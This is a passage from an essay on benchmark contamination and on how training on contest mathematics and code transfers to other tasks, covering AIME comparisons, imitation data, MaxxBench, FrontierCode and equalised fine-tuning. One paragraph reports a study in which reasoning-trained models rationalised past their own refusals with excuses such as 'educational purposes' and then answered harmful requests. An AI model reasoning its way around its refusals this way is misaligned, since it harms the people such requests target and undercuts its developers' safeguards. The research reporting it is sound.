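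Most contests are short, so their scores are imprecise. For a model that solves 80% of AIME problems, the standard error is about 7 points on one year's exam and about 10 points on the difference between two years. A 10-point drop is therefore not unusual, and chance could plausibly explain any drop much smaller than 20 points. One exam may also be harder than the other, which adds to the uncertainty.

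Wang and colleagues' results show how misleading the comparison can be.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after clean fine-tuning | 23.5% | 24.8% | −1.3 |
| Same, with half of both exams leaked | 32.7% | 31.6% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, as released | 43.3% | 33.3% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as released | 53.7% | 39.3% | 14.4 |
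| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as released | 62.8% | 44.4% | 18.3 |

The model known to be contaminated did about equally well on both exams, because the researchers had leaked half of each into its training data. Comparing scores between years reveals a leak only if one of the exams was not in that data.

The three models from DeepSeek look more suspicious. DeepSeek released them in January 2025, a few weeks before that year's AIME, so their training data could have included the 2024 problems but not the 2025 ones. All three did worse on the later exam. But each difference has a standard error of 12 or 13 points, and even the largest is less than one and a half standard errors. The three results are also not independent evidence, because all three models took the same 60 problems, and a 2025 set that happened to suit such models badly would lower all their scores. The cleanly trained Qwen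 model did no worse in 2025, which is some evidence that the later exam was not harder for everyone. But it solved only about a quarter of the problems, and two exams with equally many easy problems may differ in how many hard ones they have.

Adding contests to get 120 problems a year instead of 30 cuts the standard error of the difference from about 10 points to about 5. If the extra contests come from other organizers, they also test whether the model can handle other topics and answer formats. The next AIME cannot test that, because it will keep the same style.

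Comparing several models on the same two exams also helps, because a harder exam should lower all their scores. The most informative comparison is with models whose training ended before both exams or after both. If those models score about the same on both exams, but a model that could have seen only the older exam scores 25 points lower on the newer one, familiarity is a reasonable explanation.

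### The same solution in a different story

Thankaraj and colleagues studied training on imitations of a benchmark in a controlled experiment presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained models of different sizes with added artificial data that closely resembled a benchmark but contained none of its test problems, and compared the results with those of training on the test problems themselves.

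Their Inflation Score uses a second set of problems, which the developers kept out of training and which requires the same abilities as the benchmark. It also requires a control model trained without the added data. The definition is

Inflation Score = (benchmark score − held-out score, with the added data) − (benchmark score − held-out score, without it).

We can apply this to the invented model from the transfer-ratio calculation. With the targeted data, that model scored 90% on the benchmark and 74% on new contests, a gap of 16 points. Its control scored 72% and 62%, a gap of 10, so the Inflation Score is 6 points. We subtract the control's gap because the new contest problems may simply be harder, which would lower both models' scores. Subtracting cancels out that part of the gap.

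The main finding is that training on imitations can inflate a benchmark score as much as training on the test set does. This is a serious problem for the source rule, which forbids only the second. The finding does not mean that all practice on similar problems has this effect, because Thankaraj and colleagues set out to produce data close to a benchmark. A varied collection of contest problems is much less concentrated around it.

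To find out what the models had learned from the imitations, the researchers rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the story, much like the valves in the table above. Models trained on the imitations did substantially worse on it. A model that had learned the mathematics in general form should have coped with the new stories, so the researchers take the drop as a sign of shortcuts specific to the benchmark. An unfamiliar setting can make a problem harder for any model to read, but their interpretation seems right provided that models trained without the imitations lose much less.

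A model can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer takes every GSM8K test question and has a language model write fifty word problems with different stories but the same solution steps. A model trained on these has been trained on the same changes that the rewrite makes, so it may do well on both versions even though it has seen the solution to every problem. A replica would test that model better, because new problems need not follow the same steps. For a model that has learned GSM8K's usual phrasing, the rewrite is the better test, because a replica keeps that phrasing.

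Thankaraj and colleagues also looked for ways to recognize such data before training. A common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and removes training examples whose embeddings are too close to those of test problems. Comparing gradients identified the specialized data better, though it also made mistakes. A gradient records how training on one example would change each of the model's parameters. If two problems have similar gradients, training on one also trains the model for the other, even when they have few words in common.

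Finally, the researchers audited 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found similar patterns, so the effect is unlikely to occur only in laboratory experiments. The audit is weaker evidence about any single model, because developers rarely release a second copy trained without the suspect data. Without that control, a large gap between a model's scores on GSM8K and on a rewritten version could come from imitation data, a leak, or a general weakness with unfamiliar stories.

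### A familiar task with a new requirement

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the correct answer, whereas a rewrite like Factory-GSM keeps it the same. It takes coding tasks from DeepSWE, alters a requirement or the starting code, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. For example, a changed task might require lowercase filenames. The idea is that a programmer who understands the task can handle a small change, while a model that has learned what a DeepSWE solution looks like may produce the usual one.

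The team behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test with two models on 89 tasks, running both versions with the same software.

| Version of the tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Changed | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Each model attempted the original tasks four times and the changed ones twice. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives each drop a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The true error is probably smaller because each changed task is matched to an original, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.5-point difference between the two models' drops could easily be due to chance, so the result does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro depends more on familiarity than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

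The team suggests that the models may be overfitting, meaning they have adapted to particular tasks at the expense of similar ones. But the changed tasks may be harder. An added requirement gives a model another way to fail, and altered starting code may be more awkward to work with. The updated tests are also newer, so fewer people have had a chance to find mistakes in them. Similar drops in two models don't rule out any of these explanations.

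There is also reason to doubt that the models had memorized solutions to the original tasks. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects involved, so a model could not have learned them from those projects' public code. That makes leaks less likely, though a developer could still study the benchmark and produce similar tasks.

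Another possibility is that models follow convention when they should follow instructions. A model trained on millions of projects with capitalized filenames may capitalize the next one regardless of the request. That would be a real defect, but unrelated to DeepSWE. An evaluator could check by putting the same odd requirement into tasks from projects that no benchmark uses. If the model ignores it there too, the problem is a general habit.

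The failed attempts would be better evidence than the totals. If a model given a changed task carefully builds what only the original asked for, it probably knows the original, whereas if its attempts fail in various unrelated ways, the changed task is probably just harder. In a test on another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after the researchers changed the task to contradict it, which greater difficulty would not easily explain.

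Benchmark makers could also control for difficulty in advance by writing two versions of every task and tossing a coin to decide which to publish and which to keep secret. Neither set would then be systematically harder, so if models did consistently better on the published versions, the likely reason would be that those versions were public. MaxxBench could not do this because it started from tasks that were already published.

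### Harder successors

When a more difficult benchmark replaces an older one, scores normally fall. The fall alone is almost no evidence that the old scores were inflated, because the new benchmark differs from the original in many ways at once.

Part of the fall may come from mistakes in the new test. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. If the broken tasks reject correct solutions, a flawless programmer would score about 70%. A contaminated model could score higher, because it may know what the tests in those broken tasks expect.

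FrontierCode allows a better comparison because its creator, Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin, has published scores for eight models on two versions of the benchmark. Its tasks come from maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task and turned their own judgment into grading criteria. A solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero.

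Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks are larger than version 1.1's, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The new version also has more blocking criteria and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For instance, if a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the model should fix both. The scores below use each model's best reasoning-effort setting.

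| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

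Unequal drops in score are more informative than equal ones because every model faced the same increase in difficulty. If all eight models had lost 20 points, harder tasks could explain it, or all eight developers might have prepared equally hard for the old version, and we would learn nothing about a particular model. Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points on the old version and leads by 17 on version 2.0, so the two models must differ in something that matters on the new version by more than their old scores suggested.

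That could result from preparation for version 1.1, which would have raised Grok 4.7's old score without helping much on the new tasks. It could equally result from weakness in a real skill that the old tasks hardly required, such as keeping track of a change that runs through many files. A model could have this weakness even if its developer had never looked at FrontierCode.

The old version may also have distinguished poorly between models. If many of its tasks were either easy for all eight models or too hard for all of them, only the remaining tasks could separate them, and large differences in ability would produce small differences in score. A successor with more tasks of intermediate difficulty would spread the same models' scores further apart. Cognition offers a similar interpretation, that version 2.0 separates tiers of models more clearly.

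The order of the models supports this. Apart from SWE-2, only Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed places between the two versions, and they were 0.3 points apart on the old one. A straight line fitted to the eight pairs of scores comes within about 2.5 points of every model's new score except SWE-2's. Each additional point on version 1.1 goes with about 2.5 more on version 2.0. Grok 4.7's drop of 19 points is therefore about what we should expect given its old score, even though Claude Opus 5.5 dropped only 9.

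SWE-2 is the exception. The line predicts a score of about 32% on the new version, but the model scored 24% and fell from third place to sixth. An evaluator looking for training aimed at version 1.1 would start with this model. But one of the eight models will always be furthest from the line, and a model built for small, quick coding jobs would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator could write new tasks of the same size and standard as the old ones. If SWE-2 does as well on those as it did on version 1.1, its trouble is with larger and more demanding work. If it does much worse while the other models keep their scores, familiarity with the old tasks becomes the more likely explanation.

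## What training on competition mathematics and code carries over to

Testing a model on a new version of a benchmark can show that its earlier gain was narrow, but not which training caused the gain. To find the cause, researchers train copies of one model on different material and test every copy on tasks outside that material. Almost all published experiments of this kind use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026. We can use these experiments to study causes, but we have to look at what the commercial models have done to see how far ability now reaches.

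### Copying solutions and finding them

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had been pretrained but not trained further, and trained copies of it only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after discarding those with wrong answers. They trained another on the same problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer was right.

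The table gives their scores. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, GPQA-Diamond of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval of requests with precise instructions.

| | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.0% | 29.7% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| After copying solutions | 52.0% | 21.9% | 55.9% | 42.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 70.0% |

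Both copies improved greatly on the AIME, by similar amounts, so that score alone gave little reason to prefer either one. But the copy that imitated solutions got worse at programming and far worse at following instructions, while the other copy gained 10.9 points at programming, about a quarter of its gain on the AIME.

A likely reason is that imitation pushes every word the model writes toward another model's choice, including words that don't affect whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so its writing changes less. Huan and colleagues asked both copies to write a resignation email. In the reinforcement-trained copy's reply, only 14 tokens ranked differently than in the original model. The imitation-trained copy's reply had 158, including many instances of "wait" and "alternatively", which help with a hard problem but not with an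 email.

The test scores are a better guide here than the team's summary measure, which divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. A low starting score inflates percentage gains. On ACPBench, a planning test, the original model scored 10.7% and the trained copies all scored above 65%. Without that test, the measure falls from about 80 to about 15 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

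The poor result for imitation turned out to depend on when the researchers stopped. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the experiment with the same starting model. (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning, is the usual name for training on worked solutions.) After one pass through about 20,000 solutions they saw the same weak transfer, and then they kept going. Several of the scores outside mathematics fell at first, recovered, and by the eighth pass stood above where they had started. The team also tried other training data, with these results after eight passes:

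| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics solutions with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions, final write-up only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown puzzles with full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, involves hardly any of the mathematics in the AIME. Yet practicing it raised a model's AIME score by 27 points, while training on polished solutions to real mathematics problems raised it by two. Most of what carried over must have been the habit of trying something, checking it and going back if it fails. Weaker models given the same solutions mostly learned to write at greater length.

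This complicates the comparison between the two developers who each trained on 17,000 problems. If the useful part of the training is the habit of checking, imitations of the AIME might teach it about as well as a varied collection of problems would. The narrowness of the imitations could matter a good deal on other mathematics contests and very little in programming, though nobody seems to have tested this.

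Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another way the earlier comparisons were unfair. Reinforcement learning typically lets a model make eight attempts at each problem, whereas the imitating copy gets one solution to learn from. When the researchers gave the imitating copy about 138,000 attempts to imitate, it did about as well outside mathematics as the reinforcement-trained copy. About 98,000 of those attempts ended in a wrong answer, and including them helped, perhaps because much of their reasoning was sound. The best mixture of attempts did better than reinforcement learning, but nine-tenths of it came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the method doesn't replace that stage.

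In these experiments, the training method matters at least as much as the choice of problems, but much of the difference between methods comes from how much material each usually provides and how close that material is to the model's own writing. Developers commonly use both methods. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which imitation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results once researchers had fixed bugs in the training software. In a dispute about a particular model, outsiders therefore could not tell how far its training carried over even if they had a complete list of its training problems.

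### Gains that were already there

Some apparent transfer is only the model learning to answer in the right format. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, reinforcement learning on contest mathematics raised the average on twelve other tests from 33.8% to 43.8%. Three of the twelve account for about eight of those ten points, and the original model had scored around 10% on two of the three. One of these two is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Some of the imitating copies scored about 1% on it, far below chance, presumably because the checking program couldn't read their answers. A large gain on such a test may mean only that the model now gives answers the program can read.

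*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a case where transfer can be distinguished from learning the answer format. The researchers trained a model to produce counterexamples, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that were not in their training data. The original model scored 13%, largely because it didn't follow the required answer template. Imitation training raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%. The paper attributes the real transfer to the second stage, which would account for 10 points of the 52-point gain. Much of the rest came from correcting a starting score that was too low because of the template.

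Mathematics scores can also rise without training on mathematics. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six fields. Scores in mathematics, programming and science tended to improve even after training in another field. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do improved mainly after training on those tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same with a newer, smaller model, whose MATH-500 score rose after training in any of four fields.

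Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, which almost any reinforcement learning then brings out. If that is right, researchers should train a control model on something other than mathematics, or they will credit contest problems with an improvement that other problems would also have produced. Transfer to unfamiliar fields can be very limited. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly for mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 but 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with their belongings. The team's own model of the same size, trained on all six fields, including such puzzles, scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 and 45.2% on zebra puzzles.

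A score might also rise after almost any training because the model has already memorized the test. Several teams had noticed that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the training program assigned rewards at random. The same procedure did little for Llama models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a Qwen2.5 model built for mathematics the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The corresponding figures for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a more recent test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word.

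Random rewards can raise a score. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a safety limit in the training method, which restrains each round of training from changing a token's probability by more than a fifth. Suppose the model gives the next token of a memorized solution a probability of 85%. If random updates push this below 68%, the method tends to pull it back up. The upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so the method never pulls the token back down. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write. A token with a probability of 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, both within reach, so random rewards don't tend to strengthen it in this way.

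To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. Long sums are not much like contest problems, and their reward gave partial credit, so something other than memory could explain the difference between the two tests. The completed problems are still direct evidence of a leak.

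MATH-500 is also one of the tests on which practice in unrelated fields appeared to help, so some of that transfer may have been recall. The team found similar memorization in Qwen3, the model family that Huan's and Ren's teams used. A leak of mathematics problems can't explain why their models got better at programming, but it could have inflated the gains on AIME 2024. If so, the share of the mathematics improvement that carried over to programming is larger than it looks.

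### New contests

The next AIME will contain harder versions of familiar problems, problems that combine familiar methods, and perhaps one or two that need an idea the model has never practiced. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested these three kinds of problem separately in *OMEGA*. They wrote programs that generate 40 types of problem and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems at a time.

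| What the test requires | Example of practice | Example of test |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | The same for a 12-sided polygon |
| A combination | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| A new method | Solve polynomial equations by testing likely roots | Solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 |

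Practice helped with harder problems of the same type, but the gains varied widely between types. On logic puzzles, where the model had solved about 30% before training, reinforcement learning added 61 points at the practiced difficulty and 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The benefit also disappeared as difficulty increased. For greatest common divisors of large integers, the model solved 3% of the hardest problems both before and after training, even when it had practiced at the level just below.

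Training carried over less well to problems that combine methods. The model often became good at both skills in a pair without getting much better at problems that needed them together, and it did not improve on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The largest gain from a pair was 15 points, and replacing either skill with a neighboring one reduced it.

Scores mostly stayed close to zero on problems that needed a new method. Testing likely roots fails on the equation in the table because it has no rational solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, an easily solved quadratic in t⁵, but nothing in the practice problems suggests this substitution. In one case, training on standard matrix problems raised the model's score on those by 56 points but lowered its score on unusual ones by 30 points, from about 70%.

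The model was small, and each run trained it on only one or two types of problem. Training on thousands of types might produce a model that combines skills more and is less rigid. These 2025 results don't establish a limit on language models, which have since solved research problems that required new ideas.

Training on harder problems can improve a model's results on hard contests but worsen them on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier mathematics from their training data, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, a difference of less than two problems, while the score on a test of simple programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

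Practice on contest problems is a sound way to raise a model's score when the score is used to claim that the model will do well on new contests. Most contest problems are variations on known types, and models do get better at variations they haven't seen. The claim is weaker for contests that emphasize unusual problems, so a developer should show results on such a contest instead of inferring them from the AIME.

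### Practical software

Mathematics practice helps with short programming problems. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that depend on knowledge. The mathematics copy also improved at programming, and more reliably than the programming copy improved at mathematics. But the programming tests in this study, like those in the studies by Huan, Ren and Cheng, are mostly self-contained exercises. They show that skill carries over between two kinds of contest, but they don't measure whether either kind helps with the work Sutskever's competitive programmer would be hired to do, which is changing a large existing program.

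Even training on realistic bug repairs can teach only narrow skills. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined seven models that other teams had trained on records of bug repairs to do well on SWE-bench. They built three new tests from Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tests require a model to write a missing function, finish a half-written one, or repair a broken one. If the training had taught the models to work on Django's code, their scores on these tests should have improved.

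Gains on SWE-bench mostly did not carry over to other tests. SWE-agent-LM-32B, one of seven models tested, had improved from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench. On a new repair test, it scored 40.1%, compared with 47.4% for the model it was built from, and it also did slightly worse than that model on LiveCodeBench. Across the seven models and four tests, scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10.

Each of the Django tests has about 360 problems and each model got one attempt, so many of these differences could be chance. The results support the conclusion that there was no general improvement and, less strongly, that there was some harm. The models were also at a disadvantage because they had been trained to search through files and run commands, as an employer would let them do, but the tests required them to answer in a single reply. Still, a programmer who had become better at understanding Django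 would presumably have improved at least a little on all three tests.

The model with the most improvements, DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark), was trained with reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, but the model also started from a different base model, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Some training that has nothing to do with code helps more. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) compares a model on 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro before and after training on office tasks. After the training, the model ran a formal test of its changes in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416, and spent less time rereading. These are habits of careful work, much like the checking that carried over from Countdown. The figures don't prove that these habits caused the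 better results, though it would be surprising if testing made no difference.

A gain on contest problems is decent evidence that a model will write short programs better, but weak evidence that it will work better on large ones. Contest training might help with large programs by teaching the model to check its work, but most of the relevant experiments have not measured this. A company that wants a model to fix bugs and add features should look for gains on several kinds of repository work, including kinds the developer did not train for.

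### Research mathematics

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Understanding AI* reported that month that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct. The month before, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch, they contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, though OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day.

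Familiarity with a benchmark cannot explain these results. The models had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorize and no set of similar solved problems to imitate. Contest scores may have concealed other things, but some of the models that do well on contests can do mathematics that no one had managed before.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether contest practice produced that ability, because it mostly concerns how people used the models. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when, by his account, Claude got ahead of him. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven. Outsiders have neither the training data nor, as a control, a copy of either model trained without contest problems.

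Contests plausibly deserve some of the credit, because they supply many problems for reinforcement learning, and the Countdown experiment suggests that the habits such practice teaches can transfer to very different tasks. But the models also had more computing power, better pretraining, a large research literature to learn from, and probably practice on many other tasks. A 17-million-line Lean proof also requires organizing work on a far larger scale than any contest problem does. These results don't show whether contest practice was essential or a small part of the training that other problems could have replaced.

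AIME scores are almost no help in judging whether a model can do research mathematics. The best models are already so close to a perfect score that a model able to settle a famous conjecture could barely score higher. A better test is to give the model open problems and check its proofs.

### Work without a checkable answer

A program can check a formal proof in research mathematics, much as it can check a contest answer. Much paid work can't be checked this way. Most transfer experiments come no closer to such work than tests of law, medicine and finance, which are only a rough substitute because they also have answer keys.

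The evidence from those tests conflicts. Hu and colleagues compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields covered by that training and lost 3.2 in others, where changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. In the controlled experiment, the copy trained on mathematics got worse at questions about law, medicine and finance. But Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-trained model improved on everyday tasks such as answering questions about a passage in conversation, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%.

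The models' starting points may explain the disagreement. Huan's team began with a model that had only been pretrained and often could not produce a usable answer, so almost any practice at answering could help. Hu's team chose models that could already follow basic instructions, which is closer to the situation of a developer adding contest problems to a working product. The models also differed in size, from 14 billion parameters in Huan's controlled experiment to 1.5 billion in Hu's, which could also matter. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) supports a middle position, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other abilities better than imitation does but adds little to them.

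Unwanted habits can carry over too. Ren and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics solutions with full reasoning became more likely to comply with harmful requests. In their reasoning, the models would write an excuse, for instance that the request was for educational purposes, and then answer. Refusals fell much more than after training on the same solutions without the reasoning, so the models seem to have applied their ability to keep working on an obstacle to their own refusals.

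The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. These projects are very different from contest problems, so such a large gain is strong evidence that models have improved at more than tests with integer answers.

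The rise on this index can't be credited to contest problems either, because in the same year developers improved nearly everything else about these models, including how well they use software and how long they can work on one task. They may also have trained the models on similar projects. Some of the rise could even be inflation, since companies now report the index as a benchmark.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The rise on the index doesn't contradict them, because performance on open-ended work can improve a great deal while performance on checkable work improves faster. Training methods give some reason to expect this gap, since reinforcement learning works best where a program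 can check the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the freelance projects.

A gain on contest problems is almost no evidence that a model has improved at work such as advising or editing. The controlled experiments find small effects in both directions, and the impressive results come from models whose training outsiders cannot break down into its components. A developer who claims that better mathematics has made a model a better adviser or editor would need to show human ratings of its advice or editing alongside ratings for a copy given the same amount of practice on something else.

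## Preparing every model equally instead of forbidding preparation

Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model trained on, so they can hardly enforce rules about its training data. Computer scientist Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen argues that evaluators should stop trying, because developers will always prepare for tests that matter. The group proposes that evaluators instead give every model the same further preparation just before the test. If a model was ahead only because it had practiced more, its lead should then disappear.

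Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compare such training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and people argued fiercely about the results. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train. The proposal to prepare every model equally goes further, as if the organizers had brought every runner to Mexico City for a month before the race.

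The proposal does not excuse training on test data, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still call wrongful. Extra practice would not make a model forget answers it had memorized. It would only spare evaluators from having to decide the harder question of whether practice on similar problems, such as the second developer's 17,000 AIME-style problems, is legitimate.

### Fifty-six models

Training on the test task, the paper's term for using knowledge of the evaluation tasks in training, is often open and deliberate. Qwen's developers, for example, mixed requests and responses into their pretraining text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of theirs to look more like question answering. The developers of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma trained trial models on different mixtures of text and used benchmark results to choose between them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches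 Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the top-scoring tenth of the text. Under HELM's distribution rule, much of this would be contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but think it makes scores misleading.

To find out how misleading this was, the researchers tested 56 base models, which had been through pretraining but no separate fine-tuning. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and were tested on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question. The researchers compared models trained before and after November 2023 because developers' reports had begun to mention practices like Qwen's late that year.

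Newer models also tend to use more computing power, which raises scores by itself. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it trained on. By this measure, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens used about as much as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

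A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy.
- C is its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- cₑ is the point, on the logarithmic scale, at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
- α is how fast accuracy rises with compute beyond that point.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
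- θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The estimate of θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot, some from random guessing, while newer ones gained comparatively little. Afterward, the estimate of θ was within half a percentage point of zero on both benchmarks.

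The researchers also tested whether practice could produce such a gap by fine-tuning some of the older models on the same material and keeping untouched copies as controls. The fine-tuned models outscored the controls by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, a lead much like that of the newer models. After both groups received the full preparation, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

### What the newer models had learned

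A vanishing gap doesn't show what the newer models had practiced. For multiple-choice tests, the paper has better evidence. An evaluator can list the options and ask the model to pick a letter, as MMLU does, or can leave the options out, compare how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. The second method is called cloze evaluation. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use it. The researchers ran all three benchmarks both ways, with these gaps between newer and older models, in percentage points:

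| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps under 2 points is statistically distinguishable from zero. The questions are the same in both formats, so newer models should have been ahead in both if they had memorized the questions or knew more. They were ahead only when they had to choose a letter. This is convincing evidence that most of their lead on MMLU came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions, which is a quirk if people read the score as a measure of knowledge.

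GSM8K has no such second format, so the evidence there is harder to interpret. A model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems presumably learns some mathematics. The older models may have caught up because the researchers taught them in a few days what the newer ones had already learned, in which case the 19-point lead reflected a real difference in mathematical skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could accept this, since they never describe this training as cheating. But then the result shows only that the lead came from practice, not how much of it was score inflation.

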